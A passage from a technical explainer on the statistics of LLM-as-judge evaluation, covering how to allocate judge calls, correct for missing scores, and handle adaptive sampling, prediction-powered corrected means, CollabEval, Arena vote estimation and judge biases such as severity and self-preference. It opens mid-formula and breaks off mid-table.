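σ²_question / n + σ²_answer / (n × m) + σ²_rest / (n × m × K) + (σ²_judge / K) × (P − K) / (P − 1).

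Here σ²_question measures how much the answerer's scores vary from question to question, and σ²_answer measures how much they vary between its answers to the same question. σ²_judge measures how much the judges' average offsets from the panel mean vary, and σ²_rest contains repeat noise and the remaining interactions.

The last term doesn't contain n or m, so adding questions or answers doesn't change it. It equals σ²_judge with a single judge and zero with the whole panel. On MT-Bench's 80 questions, with one answer per question and one judge, the first three terms for GPT-5.2 add up to 0.016 and the last is 0.339. Similarly, Anand found that under MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two judges on 30 questions gave the same reliability, 0.75, as one judge on 77.

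Zhu and colleagues compare three ways to allocate a budget of B judge calls per question, with a single judge as a baseline. The variances below omit the question term, which is the same for all four, and are multiplied by n × B. The last column gives the share of 5,000 resampled evaluations in which the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice, with B = 5 and a panel of five judges.

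| Allocation | Variance × nB | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Top model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | σ²_answer + σ²_rest + nB × σ²_judge | about 200 | about 170 | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | σ²_answer + σ²_judge + σ²_rest | 1.87 | 1.26 | 32.8% |
| All P judges for each answer | P × σ²_answer + σ²_rest | 2.32 | 0.83 | 27.2% |
| Round-robin (CyclicJudge) | σ²_answer + σ²_rest | 1.37 | 0.83 | 20.0% |

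Round-robin assignment scores a different answer with each call and gives each judge the same number of answers, so the offsets cancel. Having all the judges score each answer also cancels the offsets, but at this budget it covers only one answer per question. Random assignment covers five, but the number each judge scores varies by chance.

The average rank correlation with the panel's ranking of the five models was 0.716 with a single judge and 0.980 with round-robin. With 50 calls per question, round-robin changed the top model in only 0.2% of evaluations, while a single judge still changed it in about half. The 20% at five calls is partly due to the panel's top two models being only 0.03 points apart on a ten-point scale. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental health support sessions, the single judge changed the top model in 20% of evaluations, and the other three allocations never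 changed it.

This comparison leaves out the cost of generating answers. At five judge calls per question, round-robin needs five answers and the all-judges allocation needs one. If an answer costs ten times as much as a judge call, round-robin costs 55 units per question and the all-judges allocation costs 15. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the estimated variance between repeated answers was zero, so the extra answers brought no gain. A cheaper version uses one answer per question and one judge per answer, rotating the judges across questions. With 80 questions and five judges, each judge then scores 16 answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend shuffling the questions first, so that the rotation does not line up with their topics.

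Round-robin cancels only a judge's average severity. A judge may be lenient on reasoning and strict on creative writing, and its effect on the average score then depends on which questions it receives. This error shrinks with more calls but does not vanish. Individual scores keep their judge's full offset, so using them still requires estimating severity. A bias that all the judges share also stays in the average. The proof assumes equal prices for all judges and the same number of calls for every question.

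### Scores that are missing for a reason

An evaluator can choose which calls to make but cannot control which ones return a usable score. Some of Anand's judges were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the score, and they returned empty replies when the token limit allowed only for the score. The reported design did not show that a judge had dropped out of the panel. If judges need longer reasoning for difficult answers, such a limit removes mostly those answers' scores.

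DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, check for faults like these before using any scores. For each judge and metric, they count missing, off-scale, duplicated and constant scores, then repair, rerun or flag them. They also look for answers that stop mid-sentence, because these can still receive scores that look normal in the table. In their test on a coaching model for dental hygiene students, Granite-4.1-8B led Qwen3-8B in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and metric, but part of that lead came from truncated Qwen3-8B answers.

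Other judges' scores can show whether a judge's missing scores are random. *Discordance Minimization-based Imputation Algorithms for Missing Values in Rating Data* (Park, Kim and Zhu, 2023) applies this test to six collections of ratings. For each pair of raters, it compares the second rater's scores for items the first skipped with the second rater's scores for items the first rated. Skipped journals and films generally had lower ratings from other raters. Hospitals and companies showed no clear pattern, and one rating site tended to give skipped schools higher ratings. The same test works for LLM judges. If judge B gives an average of 2.4 to the answers judge A failed to score and 3.3 to the rest, judge A's missing scores are not random.

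The standard correction is to weight each observed score by one over its probability of being observed. Say an answerer has 50 answers worth 4 points and 50 worth 2, so its true average is 3. The judge returns a score for every good answer but for only half of the bad ones, which ramble. The observed average is

(50 × 4 + 25 × 2) / 75 = 3.33.

Each bad answer had a probability of 0.5, so its score counts twice:

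(50 × 4 + 25 × 2 × 2) / (50 + 25 × 2) = 3.

*Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (2019) applies these weights when fitting a low-rank model, dividing each squared error by the cell's probability of being filled. When the probabilities are unknown, the method estimates them from the pattern of filled and empty cells, assuming this pattern is also approximately low-rank.

*Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) warns that small probabilities make the weights unstable. A cell with a 0.01 probability of being observed counts as much as a hundred cells that were certain to be observed, so the noise in its score is amplified too. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some bias. Weighting cannot correct for cells that had no chance of being observed.

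The problem is milder when popular models are tested more often. If the chance of a score depends only on which model wrote the answer, a correctly specified additive model needs no weights, because it has a separate term for each model. The plain mean of the observed scores is still too high if the popular models are also the better ones. In a low-rank fit, the shared factors mostly reflect the models with many scores, and predictions for the others are less certain. Public leaderboards have this uneven coverage, and Li and colleagues show that it complicates efficient estimation of a low-rank tensor and the calculation of uncertainty.

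### Judges and answerers with no scores

When a judge has no scores, any severity fits the table equally well, so the best prediction from scores alone treats it as an average judge. The typical error in its estimated severity is then the full spread of severities in the panel. A new answerer poses the same problem, except that obtaining its scores also requires generating answers. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues assume a table of fixed size and leave new rows and columns to future work.

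Side information about a new judge, such as its model family or the text of its prompt, can narrow the range of likely scores, but even a closely related model can be a misleading guide. Sunkavalli compared old and new versions of the same judge models in five cases. In all five, severity shifted by more than chance would explain, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. An updated model therefore needs its own place in the table, even if the provider keeps the old name. A provider also restricted access to one judge midway through the study.

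Having every new judge first score a small set of anchor answers solves most of the problem. With the MT-Bench components, 25 anchors from different questions and answerers would estimate a judge's severity to within about 0.13 points, if the question × judge term is small. The anchors should include good and bad answers, because good answers alone can't show whether the judge stretches or compresses the scale.

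### Choosing cells as scores arrive

The patterns described so far are all fixed in advance. An adaptive method uses the scores already collected to choose which cell to score next. Many such methods come from the theory of multi-armed bandits, whose name comes from the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

Zhou and colleagues combined bandits with low-rank prediction in 2024. Their simpler algorithm, UCB-E, gives each answerer an optimistic estimate equal to its mean score plus √(a / n), where n is its number of scores so far and a is set to 1. The answerer with the highest estimate gets the next question, which is drawn at random. If scores range from 0 to 1, an answerer with a mean of 0.60 from four scores has an estimate of 1.10, while one with a mean of 0.70 from 25 scores has an estimate of 0.90. The first answerer gets the next question, despite its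 lower mean, because it has fewer scores.

The second algorithm, UCB-E-LRF, also predicts the empty cells:

1. Observe a random 5% of the table.
2. Fit 64 rank-1 models, each with some of the observed scores randomly left out.
3. Average the 64 predictions for each empty cell, and use their spread as the cell's uncertainty.
4. Pick the answerer with the highest estimate, counting observed scores, predictions and a bonus for uncertainty.
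5. Score that answerer on the questions with the most uncertain predictions, and return to step 2.

On AlpacaEval, with the judge's own model excluded, both algorithms reliably found the best of 153 models after scoring 8% of the table, while methods that did not adapt had to score 80% to 90%. On easy comparisons, plain UCB-E used slightly less of the budget than the version with the low-rank model. On harder ones, such as choosing among 205 similar prompts for mathematics problems, low-rank prediction avoided scoring about a tenth of the table. A rank of 1 worked better than 2 or 5, as expected with so few scores.

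The more recent *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) spreads evaluations over several leading models instead of looking only for the best one. It picks the next model to evaluate with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With four models, the leader gets 48% of the evaluations and the last one 12%. The paper proves that this allocation is optimal if errors near the top matter most, under a specific weighting, and all models' scores are equally variable. It applies the method to human grading of translations, where generating the answers costs almost nothing compared with grading them. When the models have been evaluated on different questions, the method predicts the missing scores with an additive model, then averages every model's scores over the same questions.

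An evaluator can also use calls to repeat the scoring of an answer. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* gives each answer a number of calls proportional to the variance of its scores. If one answer's scores have a variance of 0.04 and another's 0.36, the first gets one call out of ten and the second gets nine. The variances are unknown at first, so the method estimates them from about 20 initial calls per answer. When GPT-4.1 nano scored 1,000 answers for helpfulness, the largest error in any answer's mean score was 0.265 after 50,000 calls. Splitting the calls evenly gave an error of 0.413 with 50,000 calls and 0.291 with 100,000. Repeats reduce repeat noise but not the effects of severity or interactions.

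Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, show that when judges have different prices, each answer's whole budget should go to the judge with the lowest price times variance. A judge that costs 1 unit and has a variance of 0.4 (a product of 0.4) is a better choice than one that costs 5 and has a variance of 0.1 (a product of 0.5). The proof assumes that all judges are unbiased. If the cheap judge is half a point too lenient, repeating it reduces the variance but leaves the estimate half a point too high. The rule can also recreate the situation at the start of this section. If one judge has the lowest product for one answerer's style and another judge has it for a rival's, each answerer is scored by a different judge, and differences in the judges' severity can't be separated from differences in the answerers' quality.

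Routing chooses judges by type of example. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) starts with a small set of examples that have trusted labels. A judge joins the panel only if adding it to the judges already there improves predictions of those labels by a set amount. Some judges help only on certain kinds of examples and receive only those. On LLMBar, a test of preference judgments, routing used 3.5 calls per example and was right 73% of the time, compared with 67% for a seven-judge panel without routing. A trained combination of all seven judges had a slightly lower prediction error than routing but used twice as many calls. On two other datasets, a single judge was enough. The routing rule must rely on something known before the call, such as the task category, and the scores it leaves out are not missing at random.

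### How adaptive choice biases averages

Suppose an answerer's scores are 2 or 4 with equal probability, so its true average is 3. The evaluator takes one score and takes a second only if the first was a 4. After a 2, the average stays at 2. After a 4, it becomes 3 or 4, which is 3.5 on average. The expected result is (2 + 3.5) / 2 = 2.75, which is too low because only a high first score gets averaged with further scores.

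*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that this negative bias occurs under many common bandit rules, including those based on optimistic estimates. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) works out how large the bias is for widely used algorithms and how it depends on their exploration rules. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can also be positive: an evaluator who stops when the results look good and reports only the winner may overestimate its score.

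Choosing questions by their uncertainty also distorts the results, because those questions may be harder. Weights can correct for this only if every cell had a known, nonzero chance of being picked. A rule that always takes the most uncertain cell gives the other cells no chance at that step. A simple safeguard is to reserve part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for cells drawn at random throughout the evaluation. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) sets a minimum sampling probability because its confidence intervals require one.

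Adaptive sampling also makes errors in the model more harmful. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimated how many of 100 answers would get a judge's top score more than three quarters of the time. With a flexible model of the scores, adaptive sampling matched the final accuracy of an even rotation with 81% to 88% fewer calls, and its 90% intervals contained the true number in at least 98% of runs. With a more rigid model that fit the scores poorly, the intervals contained the true number in only 13% to 23% of runs. Adaptive sampling directed more calls to the borderline answers, where the rigid model was wrong, so the intervals narrowed around the wrong number sooner than under an even rotation.

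## Correcting averages that rest on predicted scores

Predicted scores can be close to the real ones in every cell and still give a poor average. Suppose 900 of an answerer's answers have no score, and two completion methods predict the missing ones. Method A's errors are typically 0.4 points, but they are independent and as often too high as too low. Averaged over 900 cells, they shrink to about 0.4 / √900 = 0.013 points. Method B predicts every score 0.1 points too high. Its RMSE is a quarter of method A's, but its average is also 0.1 points too high, however many cells are included.

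Prediction errors fairly often go in the same direction. A low-rank model trained mostly on older answerers' scores tends to predict similar scores for a new answerer. If the new answerer is much better, most of its predicted scores are too low.

### A precise-looking wrong answer

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 questions and a judge that scores each answer 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The evaluator runs the judge on 100 questions picked at random and uses a completion method to predict the scores for all 1,000.

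| Questions | Mean prediction | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scored | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 900 unscored | 0.702 | unknown |
| All 1,000 | 0.70 | unknown |

The obvious estimate uses real scores where they exist and predictions elsewhere:

(100 × 0.62 + 900 × 0.702) / 1,000 = 0.694.

If the evaluator treats these as 1,000 genuine scores, the 95% confidence interval is 0.694 ± 0.029. But on the 100 questions that can be checked, the predictions are 0.06 too high on average. If the predictions for the other 900 are too high by the same amount, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054 too high, almost twice the stated margin. Adding more unscored questions would narrow the interval without reducing this error.

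### The corrected mean

Over any set of questions, the average score equals the average prediction plus the average error, where the error is the score minus the prediction. The average prediction over all 1,000 questions is known. The average error is not, but a random sample of scored questions gives an unbiased estimate of it. With N questions, of which n have scores, the corrected mean is

(1/N) × Σ prediction (all questions) + (1/n) × Σ (score − prediction) (scored questions).

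In the example, this is 0.70 + (0.62 − 0.68) = 0.64.

The same sum can be written as 0.62 + (0.70 − 0.68). The evaluator starts from the mean of the real scores and adjusts it for chance differences between the sample and the whole set. The predictions are 0.02 lower on the sampled questions than on the whole set, which suggests that the sample was slightly too hard, so the evaluator raises the estimate by 0.02. The predictions serve as a control variate, an easily obtained quantity that correlates with the scores and reduces the variance of an estimate without biasing it. Statisticians call the general approach prediction-powered inference.

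Poor predictions do not bias the corrected mean, but they can add noise to it. Multiplying the predictions by a weight λ can reduce this noise. In the example, the corrected mean becomes 0.62 + λ × 0.02. The best weight is the covariance of scores and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. If the predictions are uncorrelated with the scores, this weight is zero, which leaves the plain mean of the real scores.

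The correction depends on the scored answers being a random sample. If the judge failed to score the long answers, the errors on the short ones are a poor guide to the errors on the long ones, and the evaluator needs the inverse-probability weights from the previous section. The correction also applies only to the average, so it does not show which of the 900 predictions were wrong. Nor does it remove the judge's own bias.

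### Cross-fitting

The errors on the scored questions are informative only if the predictor was not trained on those scores. Iterative SVD is an extreme case. It copies the observed scores into the completed table, so the error on every scored question is zero, the correction is also zero, and the "corrected" mean is still 0.694. A predictor that overfits has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) attributes the bias to using the same scores both to train the predictor and to measure its errors.

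One solution is to fit the predictor on 50 of the scored questions and measure its errors on the other 50. This is valid but wasteful, because both steps then have half the data. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use cross-fitting instead:

1. Divide the 100 scored questions at random into ten folds of ten.
2. Fit the predictor ten times, each time leaving out a different fold.
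3. For each scored question, measure the error of the predictor that did not see its score.
4. For each unscored question, average the ten predictions.

Each predictor now learns from 90 scores, and the correction uses 100 errors. Zrnic and Candès tested the method by estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015 from satellite images of the whole region and as few as 319 labels from field visits. Cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than either a single split or the labels alone. The intervals also varied less, because the result of a single split depends on which labels happen to fall on which side.

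### CollabEval, step by step

CollabEval, the method of Fisch and colleagues, applies cross-fitting to a table with one row per answerer and one column per question. Older answerers, called anchors, have scores for most questions. The new ones, called targets, have scores only for a random share p. The procedure runs as follows:

1. List the questions on which at least one target has a score, and divide them at random into ten folds.
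2. For each fold, hide every target's scores on its questions and complete the table with iterative SVD. This gives ten completed tables.
3. For each scored cell of a target, take the prediction from the table that hid it. For each unscored cell, average all ten predictions.
4. Compute λ and the corrected mean for each target.
5. Estimate the variance of that mean as var(score) / n − (1/n − 1/N) × λ² × var(prediction), and build the confidence interval from it.

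Hiding a fold for all targets at once prevents one target's score on a question from being used to predict another target's score on that question, so the predictions for a held-out question come from the anchors. A new model may resemble one anchor on mathematics and another on creative writing, and a low-rank fit can base its predictions on the right anchor for each.

The tests used the five datasets described earlier. On AlpacaEval, the latest 17 submissions were the targets and the 204 older ones were the anchors. MMLU had six targets and 102 anchors. On the three datasets with fewer answerers, Fisch and colleagues used one or two at a time as targets and the rest as anchors. They drew 10,000 resampled versions of each dataset and treated the mean over the full original dataset as the true value.

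Theory guarantees the intervals' coverage only for large samples, but the 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time even with less than a fifth of the questions scored. For single means, they were on average over 20% narrower than intervals from the scored questions alone when p was small, and over 30% narrower on attributed question answering. The reduction in width was largest at a p of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. With half the questions scored, it was 10% to 20%, depending on the quantity estimated. CollabEval needed about 45% of the labels to match the precision that the plain mean reached with 60%.

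Three simpler methods did worse than CollabEval. Filling in the predictions without correcting them gave intervals that missed the true value too often, and sometimes a larger error than ignoring the predictions. Using the anchors' mean score on each question as the prediction, with the correction but without matrix completion, reduced the error less. Anchor Points, a coreset method, did well on some datasets when many questions had scores, but its accuracy varied widely.

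The choice of anchors affected only the width of the intervals. Random anchors gave slightly narrower intervals than the highest-scoring ones, and the lowest-scoring ones gave the widest. The number of folds hardly mattered, since two gave about the same widths as ten.

### Same questions or different ones

Evaluators often care more about the difference between two answerers' mean scores than about either mean alone. To estimate it, they can score both answerers on the same random questions (paired sampling) or draw separate questions for each (independent sampling).

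Let σ² be the variance of each answerer's scores and c the correlation between the two answerers' scores on the same question. The difference between their sample means has variance 2σ² / n under independent sampling and 2σ² × (1 − c) / n under paired sampling. If c is 0.5, pairing makes the interval 29% narrower without using any predictions.

For single means, Fisch and colleagues found no practical difference between paired and independent sampling. For differences between two new models, CollabEval with paired sampling gave the narrowest intervals, though the plain mean with paired sampling also performed well. CollabEval's intervals were on average over 30% narrower than those from the plain mean with independent sampling, so this figure probably includes the gain from pairing. When one of the two models was an anchor, the two designs performed similarly, because an anchor has a score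 on every question that the target could draw.

Independent sampling spreads the new models' scores over more questions, which can help the completion step when there are few anchors or the new models differ from all of them.

### Several judges

These tests used one scorer per table. With 50 judges and 50 questions, each answerer has 2,500 cells, and a random 10% of them gives 250 prediction errors for its correction. Having all 50 judges score five whole answers also gives 250 errors, but from only five independently drawn answers. The errors on one answer tend to be correlated across judges, because the completion method overestimated or underestimated the same answer for all of them. All scores of an answer must then go in the same fold, and the interval must be computed from the variation among the five answers' average errors. Treating the 250 errors as independent would make the interval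 far too narrow. Five answers are also too few for a large-sample formula.

### How much predictions can save

Let r be the correlation between predictions and scores. With the best λ, the predictions account for a part r²σ² of the scores' variance, and (1 − r²)σ² remains. The corrected mean averages the predicted part over all N questions and the remainder over only the n scored ones. Its variance is therefore

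r²σ² / N + (1 − r²)σ² / n.

The plain mean of the scored questions has variance σ² / n. Since n = pN, dividing the first expression by the second gives

variance ratio = 1 − (1 − p) × r².

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.6, the ratio is 1 − 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.676. Interval width is proportional to the square root of this ratio, 0.82, so the interval shrinks by about 18%. In the example with 100 scored questions, the interval from the real scores alone is 0.62 ± 0.095, and the corrected interval would be about 0.64 ± 0.08. Halving the width would require a ratio of 0.25, or an r of about 0.91 at the same p.

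The formula can also be used to calculate the correlation from a known reduction. The calculations below do this for the reductions that Fisch and colleagues report with half the questions scored, then use the correlation to find the expected reduction with a tenth scored.

| Dataset | Reduction in width, half scored | Implied r | Expected reduction, a tenth scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed question answering | 17.3% | 0.79 | 34% |
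| WMT24++ | 12.9% | 0.69 | 25% |
| AlpacaEval | 11.5% | 0.66 | 22% |
| MMLU | 10.6% | 0.63 | 20% |
| SWE-bench | 10.5% | 0.63 | 20% |

The last column agrees with the measured gains at small p, although predictions should get somewhat worse with fewer scores. Scoring 45% of the questions and predicting the rest was as precise as scoring 60% without predictions, which implies an r of 0.67, in the same range. With half the questions scored, even perfect predictions could narrow the intervals by only 29%, because the questions are still a sample.

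The variance components from Anand's study show why high correlations are hard to reach. On MT-Bench, question, judge and question × judge effects make up 26% of the variance of a score, while question × answerer effects, three-way effects and noise make up 67%. Predictions that capture only how hard each question is for a given judge can therefore reach an r of at most about 0.53, which narrows the intervals by 13% at p = 0.1. A higher r must come from patterns in how particular answerers do on particular questions, or from other judges' scores for the same answers.

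The ratio also depends slightly on what is being estimated. The formula treats the questions as a sample from a wider population. If the evaluator cares only about this benchmark, scoring every question would leave no uncertainty, and the ratio is 1 − r² at any p. With an r of 0.6, intervals then shrink by 20%.

### Savings from choosing the questions

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) reports that Factorized Active Querying, a method for estimating a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark, matches the interval width of uniform sampling with up to five times fewer queries. To reduce queries that much through prediction alone, r would have to be 0.89, so that 1 − r² = 1/5. Since each outcome is either right or wrong, the predictor would have to be nearly certain, and correct, on most questions.

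Part of the saving comes from choosing which questions to sample. If a model has probability P of answering a question correctly, the variance of the result is P(1 − P), and the best sampling rule draws questions in proportion to the square root of this variance. Suppose half the questions have a P of 0.98 or 0.02, in equal numbers, and the other half have a P of 0.5. If these probabilities are known exactly, correcting the average of a uniform sample reduces its variance to 54% of the plain mean's. Drawing the uncertain questions 3.6 times as often as the others reduces it to 41%, a saving of about 2.4 times. A fivefold saving therefore requires more predictable results than these, and "up to" means that it is the best case.

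To keep the estimate unbiased, Wu and colleagues weight each prediction error by one over the probability of drawing that question. By default, they use 5% uniform sampling to keep the weights from getting too large. Each prediction uses only earlier answers, so the method doesn't need folds to keep the prediction separate from the score used to check it. However, the guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples. A simple bound that is valid at any sample size gave an interval of ±1.57 after 1,200 queries, which is wider than the range of possible accuracies.

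In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) find that uniform sampling sometimes beats adaptive rules for choosing questions in tests on synthetic data. They build intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks them, so the evaluation can stop as soon as the intervals are narrow enough. They report that the intervals narrow more slowly when prediction errors accumulate or when the sampling rule concentrates on a few questions.

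### Finding the best model

Evaluators who only need to find the best model can combine corrected means with a bandit algorithm. PULSE, by Tolochinsky and colleagues, uses corrected means instead of plain ones in the optimistic estimates of the UCB-E algorithm. The predicted scores come from the logistic factorization described earlier.

Suppose a benchmark has ten questions. An answerer has got three of four right, and the predictions for the other six add up to 4.2. The program draws one of the six at random. Its prediction was 0.8, but the answer is wrong, so the error is −0.8. This one question stands for six, and the estimate from this step is

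(3 + 4.2 + 6 × (−0.8)) / 10 = 0.24.

A correct answer would have given (3 + 4.2 + 6 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.84. These estimates vary from draw to draw, but their average over the six possible draws is exactly the answerer's true accuracy. PULSE averages them over all the steps in which it picked that answerer, and uses a weight λ to limit the effect of poor predictions. The average can still have the adaptive bias described in the previous section.

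The experiments compared about 2,200 models on each of two collections of right-or-wrong results, one with 12,000 questions and one with 9,500. The question factors came from an equal number of older models. To reach a 95% chance of picking the best model, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E. If the number of calls needed is proportional to the variance, the 46% reduction corresponds to an r of about 0.68, close to the values behind CollabEval's results.

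A version that treated predictions as real scores was the least accurate in every test at every budget, worse than using no predictions. Uncorrected predictions helped Zhou and colleagues' algorithm on hard comparisons, but the algorithm also directed its judge calls to the most uncertain cells.

Tolochinsky and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of finding the best model. The bound depends on an exploration parameter a, which they set to 1 in all experiments. At that value the bound is negative even for perfect predictions, so the evidence for PULSE comes from its experimental results. Their derivation of the 1 − r² variance ratio is incomplete because it compares the variance of PULSE's latest step with that of an entire sample mean. But adding up the variances of all the steps gives nearly the same ratio, as long as only a small share of the questions has been scored.

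### Pairwise preferences

On Arena, visitors vote for one of two anonymous answers, so there are no scores to average. Li and colleagues assume that each model has a hidden ability in each task category and that the table of abilities is low-rank. If two models' abilities differ by g, the stronger one wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). The votes depend only on differences in ability, so Li and colleagues require the abilities in each category to add up to zero.

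The aim is to estimate one quantity computed from this table, with a valid confidence interval. The quantity could be Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability in mathematics, its lead over Claude Opus 4, or its probability of beating Claude Opus 4. In the full Arena data, the lead is 0.63, which corresponds to a 65% probability of winning.

The estimator is built like the corrected mean. A low-rank fit to most of the votes gives a first estimate of the target quantity. The correction then adds a weighted average of the differences between the held-out votes, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and their predicted probabilities. Cross-fitting repeats this with a different part of the votes held out each time. The weights reflect how informative each vote is about the target quantity. A vote on coding can count towards an estimate about mathematics because the low-rank structure links the categories.

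Uneven sampling makes these weights hard to compute. The votes are spread unevenly over models and topics, and some carry more information than others. The information in a vote is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a win. It is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time, and 0.01 at 99%. If every comparison were equally likely and equally informative, projecting the target onto the changes that keep the table low-rank would give the weights. Otherwise, the program has to invert a matrix that records how much information the votes carry about each such change. The inversion can magnify errors in single entries, in the worst case by a factor that grows with the square root of the table's longest side. More votes are then needed to make the confidence intervals reliable.

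Li and colleagues avoid the inversion with a method they call score whitening, which divides the difference between each vote and its prediction by the information in that vote. A loss in an even match counts as −0.5 / 0.25 = −2, and a loss by a 90% favourite as −0.9 / 0.09 = −10. A further weight, inversely proportional to how often each comparison occurs, corrects for uneven sampling. The simple projection then works again, but the estimate is noisier because rare and lopsided comparisons get large weights. The version with the inversion, called the efficient estimator, has the lowest variance that theory allows, given enough votes.

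To test both on real votes, Li and colleagues kept the 30 most frequent models and sorted the votes into ten categories, which left 81,150 votes. The largest category had 7.1 times as many votes as the smallest. They fit each category separately, using all the votes, and treated the resulting table as the truth. Three components accounted for about 95% of the table's squared size, so they set the rank to 3. Because the table has only ten columns, this is weaker evidence of low rank than it would be in a larger table.

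They then drew 500 samples, each with 20% of the votes, and estimated four quantities from each sample. The entries below are the standard deviations of the estimates. The numbers in brackets are the shares of 95% intervals that contained the full-data value.

| Quantity | Separate fit per category | Whitened | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's ability, mathematics | 0.199 (99.8%) | 0.355 (98.6%) | 0.151 (93.0%) |
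| Gemini's lead over Claude, mathematics | 0.248 (98.0%) | 0.503 (98.4%) | 0.203 (95.4%) |
| Probability that Gemini beats Claude, mathematics | 0.055 (95.4%) | 0.115 (98.6%) | 0.047 (95.4%) |
| Gemini's lead over o3, technical coding | 0.140 (97.6%) | 0.378 (97.6%) | 0.116 (97.6%) |

The efficient estimator varied least on all four. On average, the separate fits had a standard deviation 1.24 times as large, so they would need roughly 50% more votes for the same precision. The whitened estimator did worse than the separate fits, which use no low-rank structure. On this data, the reweighting reduced precision more than the low-rank structure improved it.

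The coverage figures are probably somewhat too high, because the full-data values come from the same votes as the samples and so share some of their chance variation.

Low-rank structure helped more when votes were scarce. The standard deviation of the separate fits was 1.47 times that of the efficient estimator with 10% of the votes, and 1.50 times with 5%. With 2%, or 1,623 votes for 300 cells, the separate fits became unstable and the ratio rose to 5.5. The efficient estimator remained usable, but its 95% intervals contained the full-data value only 91.5% of the time.

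## What judge bias does to predicted scores

The corrected mean removes the predictions' errors but keeps the judge's. In the example with 1,000 questions, the corrected share of acceptable answers was 0.64. Suppose the judge accepts every acceptable answer and also a fifth of the unacceptable ones. If the true share is 0.55, the judge accepts 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.64 of the answers, so the estimate matches the judge's acceptance rate but is 0.09 above the true share. Scoring more questions with the same judge would narrow the interval around 0.64 but wouldn't remove this bias.

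Held-out scores can't reveal this error because they come from the same judge, and a consistent bias can make them easier to predict. Measures of consistency have the same weakness. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that clustered errors can raise Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the scores on different questions agree, so a higher alpha doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate judge.

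### Biases by their form in the table

Whether completion reproduces a bias, misses it or spreads it to other cells depends on the pattern it makes in the score tensor.

| Bias | Form in the table | What completion does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | One number per judge | Reproduces it from a few scores per judge |
| Scale compression | One factor: the answer's quality times the judge's multiplier | Additive models miss it; a model with one product can reproduce it |
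| Preference for one's own or related models | A few answerer-judge pairs, or a block of them | Misses it if the sample lacks those pairs; additive models spread it |
| Position of the answer in a comparison | A hidden variable | Reproduces it if the order is fixed; otherwise it acts as noise |
| Length of the answer | A hidden variable: length times the judge's taste for it | Reproduces it if judges with the same taste scored the answer |
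| Bias shared by all judges | Part of the question, answerer or question × answerer effect | Reproduces it, and nothing in the table reveals it |

Severity does the least harm, since rotating judges cancels it in averages and an additive model can estimate it for single cells. But the estimate applies only to the table it came from. In the CyclicJudge study by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of five judges on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

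Judges tend to compress their scores near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that preferred answers often got more than 8 out of 10 and rejected answers only slightly less. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score only 50.1% of the time, partly because of the many ties. Even when completion reproduces such scores, it can't recover distinctions that the judge didn't make.

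A single additive correction can't undo compression either. On the Brazilian exam essays in Sunkavalli's study, the judges' error ranged from +62 points on the weakest essays to −216 on the strongest, on a 1,000-point scale. In some other essay collections, compression was absent or reversed.

For graded scores, *AGORA* (2026) gives each judge its own multiplier α as well as its own thresholds β:

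P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer. If the threshold is 0 and two answers have θ of −1 and 1, a judge with an α of 2 gives them at least grade k with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. With an α of 0.2, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, so that judge's scores barely distinguish the two answers. The many-facet Rasch model described earlier has no such multiplier, so it treats all judges as equally discriminating.

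When a prediction model has no term for a judge's bias toward some answers, the bias also distorts predictions for answers the judge scores fairly. Suppose a judge is exactly as strict as the rest of the panel but adds a point to its own model's answers. The sample contains ten of its scores for those answers and ten for a rival model's, and other judges have established how good all the answers are. An additive prediction model has only one severity term for this judge, so it estimates that the judge is half a point too lenient overall. Its predictions of the judge's missing scores are then half a point too low for the judge's own model and half a point too high for the rival.

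If the sample had contained only the rival's answers, the model would have predicted no self-preference. Its predictions for the judge's own answers would have been a point below the judge's actual scores, but closer to the scores those answers deserve.

### Qwen's score for itself

Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and judge one another on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for one answer per question:

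| Answerer | Qwen as judge | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
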